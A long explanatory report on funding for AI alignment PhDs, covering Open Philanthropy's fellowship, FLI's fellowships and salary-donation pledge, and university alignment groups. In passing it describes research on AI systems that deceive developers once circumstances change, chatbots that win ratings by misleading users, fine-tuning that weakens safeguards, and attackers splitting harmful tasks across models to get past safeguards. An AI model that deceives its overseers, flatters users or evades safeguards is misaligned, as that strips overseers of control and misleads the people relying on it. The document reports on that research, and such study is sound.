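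These students would probably have had good careers without the fellowship, and several had other funding. Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle, in the 2020 class, was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. Open Philanthropy encouraged students who already had funding to apply if they liked the fellowship's mission and community. For these students, the main benefit was having a reason to think about AI risk and other people to think about it with.

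### From general machine learning to alignment

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow, usually with a few sentences on research interests. Counting the biographies that contain any form of the word "align" is a simple way to follow how the intake changed. The word is an imperfect guide, so the last column of the table counts biographies that describe the problem of getting a system to do what people want, whatever words they use.

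| Class | Biographies | Any form of "align" | The problem in any words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | 8 |

None of the 2018 fellows called their work alignment. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to prove that systems were reliable and fair even under attack, and Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn without doing damage. Both topics were close to problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Ruth Fong studied how to explain what neural networks represent internally. The other four worked on strategic games, language, problem-solving and general statistical tools.

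In 2019 the only fellow clearly working on alignment was Smitha Milli, whose advisors included CHAI's Anca Dragan. Open Philanthropy described her as working on how a system could learn what its users prefer when they behave irrationally. The next class included Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of whether models share human values. A broader definition of alignment would add two more fellows from that class. Leqi Liu wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and Open Philanthropy said Ethan Perez studied how to train systems to answer questions that people cannot answer. Perez's topic is close to scalable oversight, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2021 only Collin Burns's biography mentioned "alignment", but Tan Zhi-Xuan was working on how to infer human goals and values.

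By 2022 alignment was the fellows' usual interest. Open Philanthropy quoted Erik Jenner's hope of finding alignment techniques that would work for arbitrarily powerful systems, and Lauro Langosco named AI alignment as his main subject. The wider count excludes Qian Huang, who used "alignment" to mean making machines reason as people do. It adds Gleave, who worked on value learning, and Johannes Treutlein, who wanted to build models whose objectives stay the same in new settings. Another reader might classify one or two fellows in any year differently, but the count would still rise in 2022.

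Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. If the ten biographies that contain the word were distributed at random among all 41 fellows, seven or more would fall in the 2022 class about once in 800 tries. The rise also doesn't come only from the five students whom FLI helped to fund. Without them, three of the remaining six biographies in 2022 contain the word, compared with three of 30 in the earlier classes.

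But the result depends on which word is counted. Forms of "safe" appear in one biography in each class except 2021, which had none, so a count of that word would have found no trend. "Alignment" had also become a more familiar term by 2022, and some students may have used it for work they would have called reward learning or robustness in 2018. A few sentences written for the public are also weak evidence of what a student thought. The biographies describe students when they were selected, so we can't tell from them what the students did over the next four years or whether the fellowship changed their interests.

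The count is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was funding different kinds of people by 2022. The new staff may have preferred them, and there may also have been many more to choose from. At least five of the eleven had already worked, studied or interned at CHAI: Jenner, Langosco, Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen and Gleave. Gleave's work with the centre appears in *September 2020* (2020), a report by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund he had just joined as a manager. Among the 30 earlier fellows, only Milli's biography names a member of CHAI's founding faculty. CHAI had taken interns only since 2017, so few of them could have started a PhD in time for the first classes of fellows.

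Open Philanthropy had also paid for much of CHAI, so by 2022 it was often funding the same people at successive stages of their training. It could be more confident that these fellows would work on alignment, because they had already started, but the fellowship was less likely to change what they chose to study.

### The bet on able people

Open Philanthropy said its basic aim was to let excellent researchers work out for themselves which research was worth doing. This approach assumes that able people with the right concerns will find better problems than a grantmaker could assign, and that they will act on those concerns once they have money and like-minded colleagues, even though reviewers and advisors may reward something else.

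Open Philanthropy gave fellows a list of suggested topics, which it had collected from machine-learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain, Stanford and elsewhere. To choose among topics, its staff imagined someone building a very powerful system with the ordinary methods of the day and asked how it might fail to do what its designers intended. Most suggestions fell under reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want), reliability in unfamiliar situations, or interpretability (the study of why a trained network acts as it does).

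Each of these subjects includes a lot of work that has little to do with alignment, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. In imitation learning, for example, a system learns to copy what people do. A perfect copy of a person would never do anything she would disapprove of, but it would never outperform her. A student who makes the copying more accurate has done useful machine learning, but the problem for alignment is how a system could exceed human ability while still doing what people want.

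Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from her actions, has a similar difficulty, because a wrong model of how she chooses can make the system behave arbitrarily badly. If a system instead learns from people's ratings of its actions, the raters may be unable to judge actions that are much better than the ones they would have chosen. A student could publish on either method for five years without working on these problems, because the easier parts also make good conference papers.

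The obvious objection to the fellowship is that much of the money went to ordinary machine learning, and the fellows' biographies support this. In 2019 Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. In the next class, Cody Coleman wanted to make the best models cheaper to produce, and Dami Choi wanted to train networks faster and more reliably. Jared Quincy Davis, in the 2021 class, hoped that advances in AI would speed up technological progress. On Open Philanthropy's own view of the risks, such work could do harm by bringing powerful systems closer before anyone knows how to control them.

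Some basic research will be useful for alignment whatever its original purpose. Lyle, Stanislav Fort and Daniel Kunin all studied why neural networks learn as they do, and nobody can guarantee how a network will behave in a new situation without understanding that better. But this argument would justify funding almost any good theoretical work on deep learning, and governments and companies already paid for plenty of that.

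A better defence of leaving the topics open is that nobody in 2018 knew which ones would matter in 2022. Open Philanthropy's reading list includes a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, perhaps not the one its designers intended. A list of approved topics from 2018 would have missed this problem, which Treutlein was investigating when he became a fellow. A fixed list also gives applicants a reason to tell the funder what it wants to hear. Open Philanthropy noted that a term such as "interpretability" can mean different things to different researchers, so it asked for details of the exact problem and any experiments.

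This defence still depends on fellows using their freedom to move into alignment. The fellowship may have helped if someone who spent her PhD making training faster later does good alignment work, but if she never makes that move, Open Philanthropy paid for an ordinary degree. The biographies are not enough to show which happened, and the fellows' later careers are better evidence.

Open Philanthropy did not rely on the open mandate alone. In 2018 it also recommended $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of an effort to support early-career people who were "value-aligned and qualified". It therefore looked for shared values in some students, while leaving the fellows free to form their own views. Around the time of the last call for fellows, Beckstead and Bergal also asked for research proposals in four areas of AI safety related to deep learning. Funding was capped at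 $1 million over two years, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, a recorded version of Shah's newsletter. Beckstead and Bergal were therefore offering money both for specific topics and for students to follow their own judgement.

### What Open Philanthropy said about the results

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fellowship. Its April 2019 annual review came too early for one, less than a year after the first fellows were selected, but it shows how little the organisation then knew about the effects of its AI grants in general. In the review, Karnofsky saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where the grants were older, results came sooner, and staff had written internal reviews of their work. For AI, he mentioned only the year's largest grant, which launched a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

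Karnofsky was also setting up a team to assess the organisation's impact more independently. He said this work was at an early stage and hoped to have a much better idea by 2020 of what one or two sets of grants had achieved. He did not say that AI grants would be among them. A PhD fellowship would have been an awkward first choice, because most of its benefits would come after the students graduated.

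A fair evaluation would also need a comparison group, most obviously the applicants who came closest to winning a fellowship. If many of them also went into alignment, the fellowship probably attracted people who were going there anyway, but if few did, it may have changed the winners' careers. Open Philanthropy could build such a group from the hundreds of applications it received each year, but outsiders know only who won.

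### The end of the fellowship and what replaced it

The fellowship has had no new class since April 2022. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database still listed only the five classes from 2018 to 2022. According to a notice now on the guide for applicants, the fellowship is "on pause until further notice", with no reason or date given. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has kept the guide online as an archived page from before the name change.

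The most likely explanation for the fellowship's end is that it had come to overlap with another programme. Open Philanthropy already considered its applicants automatically for early-career funding, which paid for graduate study among other things. Once Open Philanthropy also asked fellowship applicants for a case about catastrophic risk, it had less reason to run the fellowship separately. A policy fellowship ended in a similar way. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, people who wanted to work on AI policy could apply instead for "career development & transition funding", the new name for the early-career programme. The overlap explanation is an inference from how the programmes fitted together, and Open Philanthropy may equally have lacked staff or been disappointed with the results.

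The career development programme is the nearest replacement for the AI Fellowship as a way to get PhD funding from Coefficient Giving. Its first example of a suitable applicant is a final-year undergraduate who wants to study machine learning to reduce the risks from advanced AI. As of September 2025, applications had no deadline, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within about six weeks. Applicants sent a proposal and a personal statement of at most 500 words each, a short budget, a CV and their transcripts. The programme had no fixed number of awards and no standard stipend.

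The main difference from the fellowship is that applicants for the grant must show that they cannot find enough money elsewhere, or that the money they have comes with serious restrictions, such as teaching duties or limits on what they can study. A student whose advisor will pay for drone research but not for alignment has a good case, while Brown or Maddison would probably have had a weak one. Applicants must also explain how the degree leads to a career that could reduce catastrophic risks, so the programme tests their commitment more directly than the early fellowship did. Open Philanthropy does not promise them an annual class or regular meetings, which were the most useful part of the fellowship for students who already had funding.

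Coefficient Giving's larger funding offer for technical work has moved further from the open mandate of 2018, when Open Philanthropy let students choose their topics. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had firm enough views to rank the topics itself. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical safety research, describes 21 areas, with stars beside its favourites and daggers beside those for which it set a high bar. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those marked with daggers.

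Students who look elsewhere in autumn 2026 have fewer choices than a few years ago. The Future of Life Institute has also stopped taking applications while it reconsiders its programme (*Fellowships*). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can work together, advertised PhD fellowships with a November 2025 deadline. It offered the best applicants up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, the same as Open Philanthropy's stipend, but for at most three years and only while they kept working on cooperative AI.

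## What did the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships ask of students?

From 2021 FLI offered students almost the same amount of money as Open Philanthropy did, but only for research that met FLI's written definition of AI existential safety, and only if their advisors agreed to support that research. Open Philanthropy let its fellows decide which research mattered. FLI later also began asking fellows to promise half their pay to charity if they soon went to work for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

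### Money, advisors and applications

The fellowships are named after their donor, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI had already made grants in 2015 and again in 2018, when it gave $2 million to ten researchers. In July 2021 it announced a multi-year, $25 million programme funded by Buterin, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI shared the first call for applications that September in its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), with a deadline at the end of October.

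At that point FLI wanted only people who would start a PhD in 2022. It soon admitted existing students too, if they had no other funding for AI existential safety research. A student two years into a drone project could then apply for money to change subject.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at a university in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 a year for travel, computing and other research costs. This comes to $250,000 over five years, not counting tuition and fees. FLI may extend the funding beyond five years, and it adjusts the stipend to local conditions in other countries. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, a listing of the latest round, instead describes the stipend as the normal stipend of the student's programme, up to $40,000. If so,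 a fellow in a department that pays $34,000 might get only that amount. The $40,000 has not changed since 2021, so inflation has reduced its value.

Students applied to FLI in the autumn, usually while they were also applying to universities. FLI reimbursed shortlisted applicants for the application fees of up to five PhD programmes. In the early rounds it also invited them to a session about suitable research groups, which was useful to students who did not know which professors took AI alignment seriously.

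For the 2024 class, FLI paid only if the student's advisor confirmed support for work on AI existential safety. Students with several advisors needed confirmation from each, and students who changed advisors needed a new confirmation. First-year students who had not yet settled in a group needed only one professor willing to support such work. Each July, fellows sent FLI a progress report of about a page to show that they were still eligible.

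The advisor's confirmation addresses the risk that a student paid directly by a fellowship will have money for a topic but nobody to supervise it. But a professor who is offered a free student has an obvious reason to agree, whatever he thinks of the topic. Critics in the rationalist community doubted that many of the professors associated with FLI would really support exploratory work. They also objected to FLI's request for a technical specification of the research, because a student looking for a new approach to alignment can't specify it before finding it. A student who planned to extend an existing line of experiments could meet FLI's requirements more easily.

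FLI now runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF). The partnership appears in ResearchConnect's November 2025 notice, *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, but not in the call that two fellows, Chen and Jin, circulated for the 2023 class. FLI does not explain on its fellowship pages how the two organisations divide the costs or who chooses the fellows.

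### Seventeen fellows

In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 15 PhD fellows and no class of 2026. By mid-October it had added one.

| Class | Listed in August 2026 | Listed in October 2026 | Names on the October list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 8 | Anwar, Casper, Chen, Jenner, Jin, Jones, Pan, Treutlein |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | Oesterheld, Yin |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | Bailey, Sharma |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | Jain, Moore |
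| 2026 | 0 | 3 | Duan, Thiergart, Zhang |
| All | 15 | 17 | |

Two of the three names in the 2026 class are new. The third, Yawen Duan, appeared on the August list as a 2023 fellow at Cambridge and now appears as a 2026 fellow at Oxford. He may have postponed his award or changed programmes.

After the first class, which was by far the largest, FLI never chose more than three people in a year. It doesn't appear to have published the number of applicants, so we can't tell whether it found few good applicants, lost some to other funders or decided to spend less. Money probably wasn't the limit at first. Seventeen fellows at $250,000 each would cost $4.25 million before tuition, and probably less than half of Buterin's $25 million with tuition included, though that sum also had to cover other grants. FLI accepted applicants from anywhere, but 11 of the 17 fellows are at American universities,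 six of them at Berkeley.

The five 2022 fellows whose costs FLI shared with Open Philanthropy were Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy called them "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows" when it announced the awards, almost certainly by mistake. All five were doctoral students or about to become one, and FLI lists them as PhD fellows. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four other people, none of whom Open Philanthropy funded through its fellowship.

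In 2022, five of the eight students FLI chose were also among Open Philanthropy's eleven, so the two funders would largely have been competing for the same students if they had not shared the cost. Sharing it left each funder with money for other students, but the overlap meant that fewer new people joined the field than the two separate lists suggest.

### What FLI counts as AI existential safety research

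FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. It funds two kinds of work on preventing such a catastrophe.

One is analysis of how AI would most probably cause such a catastrophe and which research could make it less likely. A student might list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing list is misguided. She might also identify a property of AI systems that makes catastrophe more or less likely, and devise a way to measure it.

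The other is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". FLI's examples include interpretability and verification, but only where they help researchers judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in circumstances unlike those it has encountered. They also include work on giving systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and on protecting advanced AI from cyberattack. Formal models of advanced AI count if they help predict or prevent catastrophes, so a student could propose something close to agent foundations if she found a professor to supervise it.

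FLI considers research on smaller harms, such as collisions between driverless cars or racial discrimination by programs that predict reoffending, valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It also excludes work that makes AI more competent in general, such as better generative models. Either kind of work can still qualify if it is part of a coherent plan to extend the results to existential risk.

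Suppose a student proposes a robustness benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well image classifiers work in fog and snow. FLI would not count this as existential safety research by default, because the benchmark would help engineers build more competent classifiers and the accidents it might prevent are not existential.

To qualify, she would have to start with a possible catastrophe and design her test around it. She could argue that a very capable system might behave well during testing and then deceive its developers when its circumstances change. Photographs of fog are of little use in testing for that. A more relevant benchmark might give a language model long tasks with unfamiliar tools and check whether it still admits its mistakes and stops when told to. She would then have to explain why results from present systems should carry over to much more powerful ones, and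 what a developer should do about a bad score.

FLI also accepts benchmarks for problems that earlier analysis has identified as important, so she could cite that analysis instead of producing it all herself. A sceptical reviewer might still ask whether scores on her benchmark rise as models improve at everything else, which would mean it mostly measures general competence. She would have a better case if some stronger models scored worse.

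Under Open Philanthropy's open mandate, the same student could have won a fellowship with the fog benchmark, if she reasoned well about AI risk, and decided later whether to continue with it. FLI wanted the research itself to be connected to existential risk every year. This made FLI less likely to fund five years of ordinary machine learning, but it also gave students less room to follow a promising idea whose relevance nobody could yet explain. Students still had some room to disagree with the field's priorities, because FLI prescribed a purpose rather than a list of topics and paid students to argue that existing lists are wrong.

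How strictly FLI applied the definition is harder to judge. It lists 15 papers as results of the fellowship, and several fit easily. Stephen Casper, Chen and Anwar worked on a survey of the open problems and basic limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings. Casper also studied how to find harmful behaviour in language models, and Duan helped to write a long survey of alignment. The other 11 papers come from Jin's research group, and some of their subjects seem far from human extinction, such as differences in content moderation between countries. These papers could be part of a larger plan of the kind FLI asks for, but their titles don't show whether they are. One of the 11 appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, so Jin must have done much of the work before or around the time her fellowship began. FLI lists no papers for 12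 of the 17 fellows, so the list is a poor record of what the programme achieved.

### The promise to give away half one's pay

FLI wants its fellows to form a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Anyone who accepts a fellowship must confirm that they know FLI considers it "a net negative for humanity" for a fellow to move to certain AI companies, even to their safety teams. Fellows don't have to agree. The view applies to companies that are not pushing for strong, binding regulation while they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which means AI that far surpasses people.

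FLI's PhD fellows must promise to donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity. Postdoctoral fellows make the same promise.

The promise applies to pay before tax, so a fellow who finishes her PhD and joins one of the five companies on $300,000 a year would donate $12,500 a month, or $150,000 a year. If she pays 35% of her taxable income in tax and can deduct the whole donation, she would keep $97,500, more than twice her old stipend. If she can't deduct any of it, perhaps because of where she lives or which charity she and FLI have chosen, she would keep $45,000.

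Stock complicates this further. If she also receives shares worth $200,000 a year, she owes the charity another $100,000 worth, but employees of a private company often can't sell or give away their shares freely. FLI's wording doesn't specify when she should value them. This could matter a great deal at Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) reported was worth $965 billion in June and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so donating half would not be unheard of there, though the founders would still be far richer than a new researcher who made the same donation pledge as the fellows.

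The published wording gives no end date for the donations. The two-year period determines whether a fellow who takes the job must donate, not for how long. On a literal reading, someone who joins after 23 months gives away half her pay for as long as she stays, while someone who joins after 25 months gives nothing. FLI may have meant something milder, such as donations that stop when the two years are over.

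If the promise is read literally, a fellow who cares mainly about money should usually wait before joining a company. Suppose she spends two years as a postdoc on $80,000 a year and then takes the $300,000 job. After three years she has earned $460,000 before tax. If she had joined the company at once and kept the promise, she would have $450,000 left after her donations, and she would fall another $150,000 behind each year after that. So for anyone planning a long career in a company, the promise is mostly an incentive to spend two years elsewhere first.

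It isn't clear which fellows the promise binds. The wording mentions xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023, so the class of 2022 cannot have accepted its awards on these terms. Neither the first call in 2021 nor the one that Chen and Jin circulated a year later mentions the promise. FLI had published it by August 2026. ResearchConnect and Oregon State left it out of their notices for the round that closed in November 2025, but both are short summaries that omit other conditions too. FLI has published no penalty for breaking the promise and no procedure for checking a former fellow's pay.

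### Is the promise a good idea?

No fellow appears to have commented publicly on the promise. Chen and Jin strongly recommended the fellowship in 2022, but under its earlier terms. The public debate has been about the belief behind the promise, that people worried about AI risk should not help companies race.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, made the case for this belief in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, which he wrote to promote a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. He divided the community into people who want their own side to build superintelligence first, and safely, and people who don't want anyone to race for it. He thought the first group tended to favour self-regulation and the second to favour binding standards, like those for medicines. FLI's promise applies the same two tests, racing and regulation, to employers. Tegmark warned that predicting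 people's views from which company funds them would be too simple, but FLI's rule treats everyone at a company alike.

As an example of the conflict of interest that worries FLI, Tegmark said that someone at a leading AI company had told him he would sign the statement if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. A doctoral student who hopes to work at the same company might be just as careful about what she publishes. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement replied to Tegmark that colleagues could sign it without harm, and that he knew of nobody who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. Another reader thought people might be more afraid of how their employers would behave in future. These accounts are not strong evidence about how companies treat critics, but fear can influence a student whether or not it is justified.

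A simpler argument for the promise is that if FLI believes these companies endanger humanity, it has good reason not to pay to train their future staff. After 20 months, the fellow in the example would have donated $250,000, as much as FLI had paid her in stipend and research money. She could still take the job, and a charity would get some of the benefit of her training.

The main objection is that some alignment research may be most useful inside these companies, where researchers can study the newest models before release and change how colleagues train them. One of Tegmark's readers expected the campaign against racing to fail, and wanted to find ways for the winning companies to avoid killing everyone. On that view, FLI's rule discourages people from going where they may be needed most. It also treats a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour the same as an engineer who makes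 them more powerful. Defenders answer that safety teams make racing look responsible and so help it continue. Which effect is larger depends on how companies and governments behave, and FLI has published no evidence on this with the fellowship.

Specialists disagree about this too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a collection of interviews with people in the field, published by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Some interviewees thought the movement had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, because this had led to a race. Others thought it was wrong to call for a pause in AI development. The sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI, whose views are closer to FLI's on this point. A funder that writes one view into its terms will probably attract students who already hold it and put off some who don't.

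The promise also does less to remove conflicts of interest than its purpose suggests. Half of a very large salary is still a strong reason to stay on good terms with an employer, and a fellow who waits more than two years before joining can keep the whole salary. FLI itself campaigns on AI policy, so its fellows depend on an organisation with strong opinions about what their research should show. Students with other funding offers can avoid the promise by going elsewhere, so it mostly affects those with no other way to pay for alignment research, whom FLI particularly wanted to help.

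### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute announced that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 and would "reflect on the program", but it set no timeline. The notice was still in place in late October. The pause also covers FLI's postdoctoral fellowships and its PhD fellowships on AI governance in the US and China. The notice concerns only new applications, and FLI has not announced any change for current fellows. If FLI reopens applications on its old calendar in autumn 2027, the next class would start in 2028.

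FLI praised its fellows' work in the same notice and gave no specific reason for stopping. The classes had been small for years, which may have made the programme seem expensive for the number of people it helped. FLI may also have shifted its priorities from training researchers towards influencing the public and governments. It classes three of the four recent projects featured on its home page as communications, including a declaration and a public campaign, and the fourth is an index that rates AI safety. However, a home page is weak evidence of how an organisation spends its money.

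The pause comes at a bad time for applicants, because the Cooperative AI Foundation, which offered some students living costs until the previous round, has also cut back. Its next fellowships, with a deadline of 20 December 2026, will pay neither tuition nor a living stipend, according to the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. This may help a student whose advisor can already pay her, but she will still depend on her advisor's grants.

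## How have university alignment groups grown, and what limits them?

A student with a fellowship still needs a professor who will supervise research on alignment. In 2016 few professors outside CHAI would have done so. By 2026 applicants could choose among groups at MIT, Princeton, Toronto and other universities, and former CHAI students or Open Philanthropy fellows led several of them. Some of these groups do little work on alignment, though, and some of the professors now spend part or all of their time elsewhere.

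### From student to professor

A graduate who becomes a professor can admit students to work on topics that earlier applicants had trouble finding an advisor for, but this takes a long time. Dorsa Sadigh finished her PhD at Berkeley in 2017 and joined the Stanford faculty. Her student Erdem Bıyık started his PhD that year, graduated in 2022, went to Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California in 2023. A student who joined him in his first year would finish around 2028, eleven years after Sadigh did.

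Few graduates become professors. Of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's roster, three are now professors: Sadigh, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac. Stanford ILIAD's *People*, the list of members of Sadigh's group, shows one of ten PhD graduates in a faculty job so far, along with two of three former postdocs.

By a rough calculation, the number of university alignment groups could double about every six years. Suppose each professor has six students at a time and each student takes five years, so that 1.2 students graduate a year. If one graduate in five becomes a professor a year after finishing, each group produces 0.24 professors a year, starting six years after it forms. The number of groups then eventually grows at a yearly rate $r$ that satisfies $r = 0.24e^{-6r}$, which gives about 12%. If only one graduate in ten becomes a professor, doubling takes about nine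 years. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that no professor leaves academia and that every new group works on alignment.

Students also move between related groups before they start a PhD. Ken Nakamura worked in Fisac's lab as a Princeton undergraduate, and Yilin Wu took a master's degree in Sadigh's group. Both then joined Andrea Bajcsy, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon who did her PhD at Berkeley with Dragan and Claire Tomlin. They are two of the four doctoral students her Intent Lab lists.

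It's hard to say how many of these groups exist because of CHAI. When the centre opened, Sadigh had been a doctoral student at Berkeley for four years, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac for three, so all three might have become professors anyway. CHAI more likely affected what they chose to study. Their groups now differ widely in how much of their work concerns alignment.

### Four groups led by former students and fellows

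Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in July 2021 and leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which has stayed closest to alignment. It studies the internals of AI systems, how they can learn reliably from human feedback, and what institutions could oversee them. One of his doctoral students, Ma, has continued his early work on assistance games. In the usual version, the designer lists possible goals in advance and the machine infers which one a person has. Ma and her colleagues want the machine to infer goals from ordinary conversation, where a person may mention something nobody anticipated.

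Much of the group's other work reflects the interests of one student. Stephen Casper, an FLI fellow whom Hadfield-Menell advised, is an author of 11 of the 14 papers that the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists for 2024 and 2025. Their topics include removing dangerous knowledge from language models, attacking models by altering their internals, and AI policy. A student with his own funding can evidently do a lot to set a group's agenda, but that agenda may change when he leaves.

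Jaime Fernández Fisac runs the Safe Robotics Lab at Princeton. He joined the university in August 2020 after working on driverless cars at Waymo. The lab's members' page lists six doctoral students, but three of them have defended their theses since May 2024. Most of the lab's research uses control theory and game theory to guarantee that a robot will avoid accidents, even when its model of the world or of the people around it is wrong. On his homepage, Fernández Fisac argues that such guarantees could also help with chatbots, which may harm people in ways that are harder to foresee.

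Kaiqu Liang, one of the three remaining students, has worked on this. People who rate a chatbot's answers for training usually don't yet know how following the advice would turn out, so a chatbot can earn a high rating for telling a customer that a product will suit him, even if it won't. Liang's method simulates the outcome before the rating is given. According to the Safe Robotics Lab, a leading conference on language processing accepted the paper on this method in 2026.

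Sadigh's Stanford group is larger, with 12 doctoral students, but it is mainly a robotics group. Most of the students describe their interests as robot learning or how robots handle objects, and none mentions alignment or safety in their description. The group still has some connection to alignment, because robots that learn from people's preferences face many of the problems of reward learning. Sadigh and Bıyık also co-wrote the survey that Casper led in 2023 on the limits of training AI with human feedback. Its 32 contributors included Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge.

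The Toronto group shows how much faster a professor can build a lab when money is available. Zhijing Jin held both the Open Philanthropy and FLI fellowships as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and a Max Planck institute in Germany. She set up her lab in December 2024, and by early 2026 it had more than 50 active members in many countries, according to its newsletter, *Jinesis AI Lab*. They include undergraduates, research assistants and doctoral students. Current and earlier versions of her homepage, *Zhijing Jin*, list at least six doctoral students in total.

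Jin's group works mostly on language models and their effects on society. One of its 2026 papers introduced a benchmark that tests whether models will help with propaganda and surveillance. Another studied how further training on apparently harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. In a 2024 paper, the group put several AI agents in charge of a shared resource to see whether they would use it up. These topics are closer to misuse and cooperation than to the problem of a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal. One of Jin's doctoral students, Rohan Subramani, has begun training other people without waiting for a faculty job. He founded Aether, a separate research group on the safety of AI agents, and has hired several full-time researchers.

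Several other former Open Philanthropy fellows have become professors, including Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon, Chris Maddison at Toronto, and Lydia Liu and Peter Henderson at Princeton. Their fields range from robustness to law and policy, as one would expect from a fellowship that let students choose their own topics.

### Professors who came by other paths

Jacob Steinhardt did his PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang, co-wrote the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and worked at OpenAI before becoming a professor at Berkeley. He is affiliated with CHAI but was never a student there. His interests closely follow those of the paper: how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, how they exploit badly specified objectives, and how people can supervise systems too large for anyone to understand in detail.

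Two of FLI's 2022 fellows, Alexander Pan and Erik Jones, have written recent papers with Steinhardt, according to ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*. Pan's paper describes training a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. If the answers are reliable, an overseer could ask what a model is representing instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour. Jones's paper, written with Steinhardt and Dragan, argues that testing models one at a time can miss the danger of an attacker combining them. The attacker could give the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without them.

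Krueger trained in deep learning at Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and others from 2013 to 2021. He then set up a group at Cambridge, where his students included Lauro Langosco, an Open Philanthropy fellow. ERA's *2024 Mentors*, in its list of people who advised fellows in 2023, describes Langosco as working on how to keep systems safe "even when they are smarter than humans". Krueger returned to Montreal in 2024 as an assistant professor. According to *David Scott Krueger*, a profile by Mila, the city's AI institute, he aims to reduce the risk of human extinction through public outreach and policy work as well as technical research.

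Both men learned machine learning without an alignment centre, and their students gained advisors with standing in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this when it set out to interest mainstream academics. But Steinhardt was already close to its staff and had advised them on early grants, so his career is weak evidence that the strategy won over people who had been indifferent.

### How much have they grown?

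How much university alignment groups have grown depends on what counts as one. Five people who studied or worked as postdocs at CHAI now hold faculty posts: Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Bıyık and Karthika Mohan, an expert on causal inference at Oregon State University. Counting groups by their leaders' training gives five where there had been none. FLI's narrower definition leaves out most work on collisions, and only Hadfield-Menell's group has a main subject that clearly fits it.

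Other organisations use "safety" much more broadly. Two of the three faculty directors of Stanford's Center for AI Safety are in the department of aeronautics, and the center's staff have interests that include checking the safety of autonomous systems. In this sense, a system that prevents two aircraft from colliding is an AI safety project. Any count of academic papers that mention safety will include such work along with research on deceptive language models, so that count can rise quickly even if the number of people working on alignment stays the same.

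Paper counts can also be a misleading measure of how much a group contributes to alignment. Jin's lab in Toronto reports 60 peer-reviewed papers and 39 preprints since its founding, whereas Hadfield-Menell's group lists eight papers for 2025. But Jin's lab has more members, publishes at language-processing conferences that accept shorter projects, and counts papers on subjects such as false descriptions of images and the choice of which model should answer a question. Some of its work must also have begun before the lab opened.

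Grants are a better measure of growth, although the figures cover only a few groups. FLI's first grants in 2015 averaged less than $200,000 a team. Jin's lab has received CA$8 million (about US$5.8 million) since 2025, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave to launch CHAI. A new professor in this field also no longer has to depend on one or two philanthropists. Jin's lab lists ten major funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), public bodies such as Canada's natural sciences research council and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with partners.

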